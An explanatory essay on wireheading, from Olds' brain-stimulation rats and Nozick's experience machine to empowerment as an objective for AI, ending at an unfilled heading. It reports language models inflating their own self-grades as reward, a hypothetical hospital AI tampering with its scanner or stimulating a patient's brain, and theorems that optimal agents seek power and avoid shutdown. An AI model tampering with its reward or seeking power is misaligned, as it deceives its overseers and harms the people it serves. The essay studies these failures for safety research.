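# Wireheading and the limits of empowerment as a proxy for human welfare

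## What is wireheading, and why is it thought a failure?

Wireheading is driving a measure of pleasure, reward or success to its maximum while losing what the measure was supposed to track. The usual example is a person whose brain is stimulated by an electrode to produce pleasure, and who feels as good as a brain allows and does nothing else. The word goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. Philosophers use the example to ask whether pleasure is all that makes a life go well, and AI researchers use the word for a system that corrupts its own reward signal. Wireheading is also the standard objection to building an AI that maximises human happiness. Some researchers propose that AI systems should instead maximise people's empowerment, meaning roughly their control over what happens next. Whether this would avoid the same failure depends on what has gone wrong for the person with the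 electrode, and people disagree about that.

### The rats and the electrode

The American psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident. He had put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and was using a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), and a large programme of experiments followed.

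*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an experiment in which rats could press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. A pair of wires, insulated except at the tips, ran through the skull into the brain. Each press delivered a weak shock lasting at most half a second, and the rats never got any other reward for pressing. A rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, by stepping on it while looking out of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode in a rewarding site, the rate rose to 200 presses an hour or more, and in the best sites to between 5,000 and 7,000.

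Olds also tested how much pain rats would endure for the current by making them cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach brain stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours endured to reach food. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps govern hunger and other drives, pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Popular retellings describe this rat, but not every rat behaved like it. One with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24 hours. Olds took this as a sign of genuine satiation.

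Olds had called such sites "pleasure centers", although he had measured only lever pressing. Later work showed that seeking a reward and enjoying it are separable. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish "wanting", a motivational pull that depends on the neurotransmitter dopamine, from liking, the pleasure a reward gives. Researchers judge liking in animals from their faces, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they showed ordinary liking when an experimenter infused sugar solution into their mouths. Wanting can also increase without liking. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, one of the classic self-stimulation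 sites, and the rats ate at least four times as much as normal while their faces showed no extra liking, and if anything some disgust.

There is less evidence from humans, but it supports the same conclusion. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brain of a young man known as B-19, who avidly pressed a button to stimulate himself. Heath wrote that the current caused feelings of pleasure, but never quoted the patient as saying so. In a 2008 study, patients whose nucleus accumbens was stimulated to treat depression usually could not tell whether the current was on. One remarked during stimulation that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral, and he went to see it the day after his operation.

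None of this rules out an electrode that causes real pleasure. The mouse study *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* found that activating one class of inhibitory neurons in the same region reproduces many of the effects of the old electrodes and appears to make sugar taste better. Drug injections into a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens can double its liking reactions. Robinson and Berridge say only that their field has mostly given up the idea that dopamine causes pleasure. Still, the animals in the original experiments may well have craved the stimulation without much enjoying it, which no theory of welfare counts as good. The philosophical argument therefore needs a case in which the pleasure is beyond doubt.

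### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while their body floated in a tank. Once inside, the person would not know that none of it was happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter. He argued that we want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. TheCollector's *Nozick’s Experience Machine* gives the example of pilots, who want to fly planes and would not settle for a simulator. Nozick also argued that we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind.

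The experience machine is harder to condemn than an electrode, because its occupant's experiences are as rich and varied as anyone could wish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the argument's target mental statism, the view that only a person's own mental states affect how well their life goes. The argument is that this view is false because it implies that nobody would lose anything by plugging in, whereas most people feel they would lose something.

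The argument is weakest where it moves from what people feel to what is valuable. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this step by asking 72 American undergraduates to suppose that they had been in a machine all along, and whether they would like to leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave when they were told nothing about their life outside. When that life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half still chose to stay. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they love reality, nearly all the students should have chosen the life in Monaco.

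De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, real or not. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, likewise attributed the usual refusal to enter the machine to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, has since added risk aversion to the explanation. But the reversed scenario is also flawed, because anyone who leaves the machine also leaves every friend and relative they have known, which is a reason to stay besides inertia. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection and also doubted that students are representative of people in general. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, accepted that the newer scenarios also distort judgment, and ran further experiments to find a less biased version.

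Attachment to the status quo explains part of the reluctance, so the reluctance is not conclusive evidence that people care about more than the quality of their experience. But the choice made by the 54 per cent is some evidence that they do. They gave up a life they had no complaint against for one about which they knew only that it was real. If they had cared only about the quality of their experience, they would have had little reason to do so, unless they were curious or hoping for something better.

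### What three theories of welfare make of a wirehead

Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Assuming the electrode works, these theories differ on how well off the person using it is.

An objective-list theorist holds that some things are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The list usually includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, and often pleasure. The wirehead has pleasure but has lost everything else on the list. This is the most straightforward objection to wireheading, but the theorist has to defend the list.

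On a desire theory a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Reducing Suffering, the website of the researcher Brian Tomasik, has an essay that shows how such a person would weigh up Nozick's machine. Let a mother's utility be her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. Suppose that plugging in lifts her happiness from 6 to 10 and, because she is no longer there to look after them, lets each child's fall from 7 to 2. She gains 4 and loses 2.5 twice over, so the total falls by 1 and she refuses. (Whether a wish about one's children bears on one's own welfare, or only on what one has reason to do, is a standing dispute among desire theorists.)

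Once inside, though, she would believe that the children were thriving and would see nothing to regret. An electrode goes further, because it can change the desires themselves. After a month of stimulation, a person may want only the stimulation, and then all their desires are satisfied. Tomasik's essay attributes the difference to when the change is evaluated. An agent that judges a change by the values it holds beforehand will reject wireheading, while one that judges by the values it will hold afterwards can endorse anything that leaves it pleased. A desire theorist who wants to condemn wireheading has to explain why the earlier desires count.

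A desire theory must also settle which wants count, and behaviour is not a safe guide to them. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a salt solution or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users told the researchers that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. It would be odd to think that those presses revealed a want whose satisfaction made their lives better.

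Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, so in their view the wirehead has lost nothing. They can defend this conclusion better than critics often suppose. The real electrodes probably gave little pleasure, so people who are revolted by them are reacting to a case that hedonists also consider bad. A rat that presses until it collapses also shortens its life, and a short intense pleasure may add up to less than a long moderate one. Much of the remaining discomfort concerns other people, such as neglected children, and harm to them makes plugging in wrong without making it bad for the person who does it. A hedonist would say that without the craving, the early death and the dependants, the wirehead is a very happy person whose happiness we find undignified.

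Another defence, which looks weaker, draws on the nineteenth-century utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who thought that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. A follower of Mill might say that the electrode supplies only the lower kind. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* compares two accounts of pleasure in the brain. On the first, a common circuit adds pleasure to different experiences; on the second, the pleasures of music and of drink have different underlying physiology. The evidence so far leans towards a shared circuit, which makes it harder for a hedonist to rank the pleasure of a symphony as higher in kind than the pleasure of the electrode.

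These arguments do not refute hedonism, so the judgment that the contented wirehead is a failure remains disputed, though most people and most rival theories support it.

### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone maximises in place of something valued that is hard to measure. For anyone but a hedonist, pleasure is a proxy for welfare, and usually a decent one, because the things that ordinarily please us, such as food, company and work that goes well, tend to be good for us. Tomasik makes a parallel point about evolution. Reward signals in the brain track what helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, and do so fairly well until the animal finds a drug that mimics the signal. A proxy that works when maximised mildly can fail when someone maximises it hard, because a strong enough search finds ways to raise the proxy without raising what it stands for. Even a hedonist, who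 thinks pleasure is the good itself, faces some of this problem, because a brain scan, a questionnaire or a count of pedal presses is still a proxy for pleasure.

### The word in AI research

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use "wireheading" to mean that an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task. They separate the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on what the system observes. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that tampering always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. Then tampering now beats working now by at least 1 − *r*, because no later rewards can exceed the 1 per step that tampering yields. They distinguish wireheading from reward hacking, a broader category that includes cases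 where the measurement works as designed but captures the designer's aim badly.

They also trained two small language models, varying who controlled the grade. When a model's grade for its own news summaries served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Much of the gap between self-grades and accuracy came from overconfidence. On the same task, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they did not affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they were the reward.

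An AI that wireheads the person it serves is a different problem from an AI that wireheads itself, though the same term is used for both. Imagine a hospital system whose job is to keep a patient happy, as measured by a brain scanner. The system could tamper with its own reward by altering the scanner's output, even though the patient may be miserable. It could also stimulate the patient's brain until the scanner correctly registers bliss. Making the scanner tamper-proof would prevent the tampering but not the stimulation. A sophisticated AI might protect its own goals from corruption, as Tomasik tentatively expects, but this wouldn't prevent the stimulation either. If the AI's goal were the patient's pleasure, it would protect that goal and stimulate the patient's brain to achieve it.

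### Three tests for a wirehead-like failure

The cases above go wrong in different ways, and an objective other than pleasure might share some of their faults but not others. This report uses three working tests to distinguish the faults when comparing pleasure with empowerment. This distinction does not appear in this form in any of the works above.

An objective gives a *false reading* when the measure is high but the thing it is meant to measure is absent. Examples are the doctored scanner and a high rate of pedal-pressing in a rat that feels no pleasure. The remedy is a better or better-protected instrument, and people can agree that something has failed without deciding what welfare is.

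A *worthless maximum* occurs when the quantity being maximized really reaches its maximum but this does the person no good. An electrode that delivers real bliss is an example if and only if hedonism is false. Measuring the quantity better would not help, because the measurement is already accurate.

The *altered person* test checks whether a score rose because the person changed while their circumstances did not. A month of electrical brain stimulation that leaves someone wanting only more stimulation fails the test. Teaching and psychotherapy also change people, often for the better, so a change in the person is a warning sign, not proof of harm. The change is most worrying when the system that caused it also gets credit for the higher score, and when the person would approve of the change only after undergoing it.

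## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry into the future state of its world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed it in the 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a drive that an artificial agent could have without anyone writing a reward for each new task.

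Engineers usually give an agent a utility function, a rule that scores situations, and they have to redesign it for every new system. Animals partly avoid this problem by keeping variables such as body temperature and blood sugar within limits, but the variables that matter differ between species. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a function that any species could use. They noticed that high-ranking chimpanzees have more mates to choose from, people with more money can do more things, and players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the everyday example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

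### The formula

Empowerment is a measure from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It treats the agent's actions as a message sent and the later state of the world as the message received. The actions made a difference if an observer who saw only the later state could work out what the agent had done, rather than just guess.

Entropy, written *H*, is the uncertainty about something before one observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and *N* equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ *N* bits. Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. For an action *A* and a later state *S′* it is

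*I*(*A*; *S′*) = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*),

which is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. It is high only if the future could turn out in many ways and the action settles which.

This value depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of action could produce, which information theorists call the capacity of a channel:

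*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*ⁿ) of *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ | *s*).

Here *s* is the state of the world now, at time *t*, and *n* is the horizon, the number of steps the measure looks ahead. *A*ⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions, and *S*ₜ₊ₙ is the state after the last of them. *p*(*a*ⁿ) gives a probability to every possible sequence, and "max" picks the set of probabilities that yields the most information. (In the original paper *S* is what the agent's sensors register, so influence that it cannot perceive counts for nothing.)

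The formula scores whole sequences because scoring actions separately can miss control that they exert together. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a world where an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the outcome shows only whether the two choices differed. Knowing only one choice leaves both outcomes equally likely, so each choice scores zero on its own. The two choices together determine the outcome, so the sequence scores 1 bit.

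### Four actions and four rooms

Suppose a person in a hallway can take any of four actions, and the later state is the room they are in one step afterwards. The table gives their empowerment in four versions of the building, with entropies calculated for the most informative pattern of action.

| What the actions do | *H*(*S′*) | *H*(*S′* given *A*) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to a different room | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
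| Two of them lead to the same room | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Each leads to its own room 70% of the time, and to each of the others 10% | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 bits |
| Each leads to a random room | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |

If two of the four actions lead to the same room, the person can reach only three rooms, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Reaching this maximum requires ending up in each room a third of the time, for example by taking each of the two duplicate actions a sixth of the time and each of the other two a third of the time. Taking all four actions equally often would yield only 1.5 bits.

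If unreliable doors take the person to the room they intended 70 per cent of the time, the person still loses more than two-thirds of their empowerment. With random doors, they visit as wide a variety of rooms as with perfect ones, but they cannot choose which. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) makes the general point that empowerment concerns intentional control, not the diversity that chance produces.

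In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one outcome, so *H*(*S′* | *A*) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of *H*(*S′*). Entropy is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Extra actions increase empowerment only if they lead to new outcomes, so an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has an empowerment of log₂ 1, which is zero. Each doubling of *N* adds one bit, so going from one reachable room to two adds as much empowerment as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

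A dead agent has zero empowerment for the same reason. Klyubin and colleagues assume that once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so only one outcome is left. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore tends to avoid dying, even without being given that goal. Empowerment can't fall below zero, and a living person who can change nothing scores the same as a dead one, whether that person is content or in agony.

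### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment is a property of a person's situation and doesn't depend on how they act in it. Someone in the hallway has 2 bits of empowerment if all four doors work, even if they always walk to the kitchen. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that the pattern of action that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to model what a human will do.

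Effective empowerment measures the same information for the way the agent actually behaves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduced the term in describing an assistant that tries to increase a person's influence. The person who always goes to the kitchen scores zero, because their action never varies and an observer can learn nothing from it. Someone who goes to the kitchen half the time, the study a quarter of the time and each of the other two rooms an eighth of the time scores 1.75 bits. Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all patterns of behaviour, including the person's actual one.

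Myers and colleagues made the change partly because an assistant can watch what a person does but has no data on what the person would do under the best possible behaviour. They also wanted the assistant to help people reach the states they head for, rather than every possible state. Their version uses a randomly chosen future moment, with near moments more likely than distant ones, and adds up the information over time. The assistant is therefore rewarded for helping a person reach states where their actions will matter later.

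A varied pattern of action scores well, but people who know what they want don't act at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person pursues each goal by a fixed plan, then for an observer who knows the goal, the person's actions carry no information into the future. For an observer who doesn't know it, they carry at most the logarithm of the number of goals the person might have. Someone with one of four possible goals therefore uses at most 2 bits of influence, even in a world that allows 100.

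*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) gives a related bound. The effective empowerment of a person's next action cannot exceed the entropy of that action, so a more predictable action has a lower maximum. The paper uses this bound to identify text so predictable that a person would gain little influence by writing it. The assistant then writes that text for them.

A low effective empowerment score can therefore mean that someone has locked the doors or that the person prefers to stay in the kitchen. The score can also rise when the person's habits change but the building does not, which cannot happen with empowerment proper. The difference matters because, according to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), recent work on assistance has used approximations of effective empowerment as its objective.

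### How researchers approximate it

According to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), true empowerment often remains an ideal because channel capacity takes so much computation. The difficulty comes from the horizon, because an agent with |*A*| actions has |*A*|ⁿ possible sequences of *n* steps. Each further step therefore multiplies the work by |*A*|, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten.

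A program can calculate empowerment in a small deterministic world by counting the possible outcomes. The standard method for a noisy world is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by treating all action sequences as equally likely. It compares the results of each sequence with the average over all sequences, shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from it, and repeats until the estimate settles.

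In a continuous world, an agent that could set a noiseless dial to any exact position would have infinite empowerment, because a real number can store unlimited information. A common remedy, described by Salge and colleagues, is to assume some noise and a limit on how forcefully the agent can act, and to treat the effects of its actions as roughly linear near the current state. The problem then splits into separate channels, and a procedure called water-filling divides the available force among them to maximize the total information transmitted. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses this approach.

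Du, Tiomkin, Kiciman and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, needed an estimate fast enough for experiments with live users. Their proxy simulates random actions and measures how widely the final states scatter. This takes little compute, but states can scatter widely without the person controlling them, so the building with random doors would score as well as the one where every door works.

Other methods train a neural network to estimate the information. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) is the usual source for this approach. In the version Belikov describes, a network predicts an action from the states before and after it. The score is the log-probability the network assigns to the true action, minus the log-probability of that action under the agent's policy. If the resulting state makes the action easier to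 predict, the action affected the world. On average, this score cannot exceed effective empowerment, and it is too low when the network predicts poorly.

Myers and colleagues instead train networks to distinguish the state that actually followed an action from states drawn from elsewhere. One network takes the human's action as an input and another does not, and the difference between their scores estimates how much the action affected what came next. Both methods learn from what the agent actually did, so they estimate effective empowerment.

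### Agents in simple worlds

Klyubin and colleagues first mapped empowerment on an infinite grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. An immovable box blocks some of the agent's paths and lowers empowerment in nearby cells to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can see and push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places. An agent seeking higher empowerment would therefore approach objects it can move and avoid those it can't. In a maze of 100 cells, the cells with the highest ten-step empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others.

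The horizon has to suit the environment. An agent that looks one step ahead scores the same in a tiny room as in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score the same and it has no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

They also describe a simulated pendulum with a motor that, at each moment, applies the force expected to give it the most empowerment next. Without being given a target, the pendulum typically swings itself up and balances upright. Tobias Jung and colleagues had earlier found similar behaviour in simulated bicycles and double pendulums. With a strong enough motor, however, the pendulum can stay hanging at the bottom, since it can reach every relevant position from there. Other settings make it swing back and forth indefinitely. So although empowerment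 needs no specified task, the designer still influences the behaviour by choosing the horizon and the motor's force.

Such an agent also will not seek out a state that someone else wants it to reach, unless that state happens to offer many options. Belikov expects that it could get stuck on a switch that has a large number of settings and responds immediately and predictably, but leads to nothing else.

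### Do living things maximise empowerment?

The original proposal was also a conjecture about biology. Salge and colleagues give a weak form of it, in which organisms have evolved to behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. A stronger form holds that organisms actually compute their empowerment, but Salge and colleagues do not claim this of animals. The argument for the weak form is that natural selection gives feedback too rarely to shape a response to every situation, so a general preference for having options would be useful.

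*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects the idea with the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness. Seligman argued that people learn to avoid situations in which their actions have random effects or none, and that being forced to stay in them can damage mental health. Empowerment is zero in these situations. The evidence fits the hypothesis, but it concerns only low empowerment, so it doesn't show that people who already have plenty of control want, or benefit from, ever more of it.

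Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the work so far is inconclusive and that the hypothesis may be too general to test except in particular scenarios. They present empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's future reproductive success. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would show only that keeping options open helped our ancestors reproduce, as pleasure probably did.

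## Why aim an AI at people's empowerment instead of their pleasure?

Advocates of empowerment argue that nobody knows human values well enough to write them into a machine, that power helps with nearly any long-term goal, and that an AI maximising people's power would have no reason to give them pleasure through an electrode in the brain. They do not rely on the idea that evolution gave animals a drive to keep their options open. Even if it did, that would not be a reason for an AI to promote people's options.

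### Not knowing what people want

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) starts from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two laws. Salge and Polani share these aims but doubt that a machine could follow the wording. Lawyers still argue about what "harm" means, and a robot that perceives the world differently from us would find the word even harder to interpret. Salge and Polani therefore propose three channel capacities that a robot could calculate without understanding language.

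Human empowerment is the channel capacity from a person's actions to what that person later senses, and a robot that keeps it high will tend to protect the person. Robot empowerment is the same quantity for the robot, and keeping it high gives the robot an incentive to stay in working order. Transfer empowerment is the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It is high only if the person can influence the robot, for instance because the robot reacts to them predictably, so it serves as a proxy for obedience.

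In one simulation, a laser barrier blocks a person but doesn't harm a robot. When the person is near the barrier, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. The robot needs no information about whether the person wants to cross.

The same reasoning could apply to any AI that serves people. It can't be sure what someone wants, because words are ambiguous and behaviour can mislead, as it did with the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless. What the person wants will also change. But whatever they want, they will probably need the ability to act on the world, and an AI can measure that ability without knowing their goals. It should therefore protect that ability and let them choose their own goals.

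The case for empowerment is also an argument against paternalism. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge recalls an Asimov story in which the robots end up keeping all the humans in some kind of safe container. A robot that minimises harm has a reason to do this, and so does one that maximises pleasure, if the containers are pleasant enough. A robot that maximises human empowerment has a reason not to, because a person in a container can affect very little.

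The weakest step in the argument for empowerment is the claim that an AI can measure someone's power without judging what matters to them. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the choice of sensors affects which abilities a robot will protect. An agent that senses only its position will preserve only its mobility, while one that can see may also preserve its access to different views. If a robot's model of a person tracks only their location, the robot will clear their path but detect no loss when they can no longer speak.

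How far ahead the agent looks is another such choice. Salge told Quanta Magazine about a computer-game companion that looked only two or three steps ahead. If the player had ten health points, the companion gave no weight to losing the first eight or nine, because a player with one point left could still do everything a healthy player could. The companion sometimes shot the player. The researchers then made lost health reduce the player's abilities and gave the player's empowerment more weight than the companion's. They could make these fixes because they already knew that being shot is bad for the player.

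We also know some of what people want. Nearly everyone, for example, wants to avoid agony. Suppose two medical treatments leave a patient equally able to act afterwards, but one is extremely painful. An AI that maximised only the patient's later empowerment would rank them equally, while one that maximised pleasure would correctly choose the less painful treatment.

The argument supports giving people enough power to pursue whatever they are likely to want. That is a case for a minimum, and it doesn't show that people always need more. Salge and Polani do not claim otherwise. They say that their measures are not a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treat safety and obedience as secondary to the robot's main task. A robot that has several ways of doing a job could reasonably choose the one that leaves people the most options, but making empowerment an AI's only goal requires a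 much stronger argument.

### Does nearly every goal call for power?

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values," because it can simply empower us. His argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as money, knowledge and staying alive.

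His first premise is that this convergence holds in realistic environments, so nearly all long-term goals require power. He adds that a capable AI will find some approximation of empowerment useful in its own planning, and that it will learn a model of itself and of other agents. If so, the machinery a selfish AI would use to estimate its own future power could estimate ours instead, and he thinks an altruistic AI would need few other differences from a selfish one. He challenges critics to say which of these claims is false. He also notes that most of the technical problems raised against an AI that empowers humans would equally prevent an AI from empowering itself.

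That reply addresses doubts about feasibility, but it doesn't settle whether an AI whose final goal is other people's power would ever let them use any of it up. An agent that gathers power as a means has a further goal that determines how it uses the power, and this AI has none.

Cannell also thinks that empowerment is an exception to the usual worry that proxies fail when someone maximises them hard. Let *V*(*w*) be how good a person finds the state of the world *w*, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they give each moment relative to the one before. The person wants to maximise the sum of βᵗ*V*(*w*ₜ) over time. Cannell claims that there is a power function *P* such that, for a wide class of values *V*, the plan that maximises the sum of βᵗ*P*(*w*ₜ) is approximately the plan that maximises the person's own sum as β approaches 1. If he is right, an AI that serves patient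 people need not know which *V* is theirs, and it would not matter much if their values drifted, whereas errors in a learned model of those values would compound.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems on the subject. In it, a state's power is roughly the reward that an agent acting optimally could expect to collect starting from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions, each of which gives every state of the world a score.

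*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates one of the results. It applies when the futures open to an agent in state *s* include a copy of all the futures open to it in state *s′*, with the same branching pattern but different states. If we start with any finite collection of reward functions, with a probability for each, and shuffle which states receive which rewards, *s* has more power than *s′* in at least as many of the shuffled versions as *s′* has more power than *s*. The theorem therefore describes a tendency across reward functions, with possible exceptions.

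The strength of the tendency depends on the environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) describes a toy world where an agent can settle in any of four places, including one dead end. Turner and colleagues had already proved that avoiding the dead end is best for at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. The 2022 paper raises this minimum to three-quarters. Over a long enough time, an agent's average reward depends on where it settles, and only a quarter of shuffles put the highest of the four rewards on the dead end. The share could be far higher in a richer world. The paper suggests that dying immediately in Pac-Man would be best for perhaps one reward function in a million.

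This is good support for the idea that agents with many different goals would avoid being shut down, but Cannell needs the plan that maximises a person's power to be close to the best plan for that person. Suppose one of the three remaining places lies to the left and two lie to the right, with no way back. An assistant that maximises a person's options takes them to the right. If the person is equally likely to prefer any of the four places, this is the correct direction half the time, and otherwise the assistant takes them away from the place they wanted.

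Patience does not solve this, because someone with β close to 1 cares almost entirely about where they settle, and people with different values disagree about where to settle. They agree on the early moves that keep every destination open, but not on which way to go once the paths divide. Cannell could answer that real choices are seldom so final, since a person with enough money who turned right could usually afford to come back. Their goals converge most where choices are reversible, as many financial ones are, and least for decisions such as whether to have children.

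The theorems also count reward functions rather than people, so a shuffle that gives the top reward to Pac-Man's death counts as much as one that gives it to winning. Human goals are much less varied in some respects. Most people want to live, which makes the case for protecting life stronger than the theorems alone do. But many people care above all about certain other people or a certain place, and a wide range of alternatives is a poor substitute for these.

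The definition of power assumes an agent that makes the best possible use of its position, but people often don't. Power also differs from empowerment measured in bits. Suppose the reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of *N* outcomes is then worth *N*/(*N* + 1) on average. Going from one outcome to two raises this from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it from 0.9990 to 0.9995. Empowerment rises by one bit in both cases. So even when more options help with most goals, the benefit of each additional bit can become tiny.

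In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim a closer connection between reward and empowerment. They study a learning agent whose behaviour approaches that of AIXI, an idealised reward maximiser that would need unlimited computation. They estimate the agent's empowerment as a mutual information minus a penalty that measures how far its behaviour is from optimal. The penalty falls to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent maximises its empowerment. However, the mutual information can stay low even as the penalty vanishes, so this doesn't establish that the agent gains control over anything. Their result also concerns an agent's own empowerment, so it doesn't directly support designing an AI to maximise someone else's.

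### Fun and relief from suffering

Cannell argues that many human drives, including those for knowledge, status and fun, derive from empowerment. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain produces motivation, objected in a comment on the essay. Evolution may have given people a taste for fun because playful animals became more capable, but he argues this doesn't mean that people want fun in order to become capable. People and animals do things for fun long before they could know that it will benefit them. Byrnes argues that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so an AI aimed only at their empowerment would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

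Cannell mostly accepts the evolutionary reading. His main reply is that empowerment only needs to cover the long-term part of what people value, which is why his title includes the word "almost". An AI could learn the short-term part separately, which he expects to be much easier. Separating the two makes sense in many cases, because it is fairly easy to tell whether someone is in pain or enjoying a meal, but very hard to predict what they will care about in fifty years.

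But short-term and long-term values don't correspond to means and ends. A young person's wish not to suffer in old age is long-term, but it is also a wish for an end. To satisfy it through empowerment, the AI must preserve the person's ability to relieve their pain when the time comes, and must then let them use that ability even if they lose other options by doing so. The reply also makes the proposal less attractive, because the AI now needs a learned model of what people enjoy, which is another proxy, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it against power. Cannell suggests adjusting the AI's discount rate to match the human rate, but people discount the future at different rates, and some people regret their own rate.

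Cannell also argues that the values that depart most from empowerment are the ones most likely to change, so building their current form into a machine could be disastrous. He may be right about that danger, but it is a reason to let people revise their values, which an AI can do without ignoring the values they have now. Byrnes objects that these values determine what kind of future people would use their power to create, so it matters a great deal how they change. Cannell answers that the values that depart from empowerment nearly all concern sex, and that continued cultural and technological evolution would lead to a varied society anyway. His claim about sex is hard to reconcile with people's wish not to suffer, which they have even when the pain would not reduce their power. Byrnes's objection succeeds against empowerment as a complete objective, but Cannell's reply leaves it as one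 part of an objective, alongside a model of what people enjoy and what hurts them.

### Would an empowerment maximiser use the electrode?

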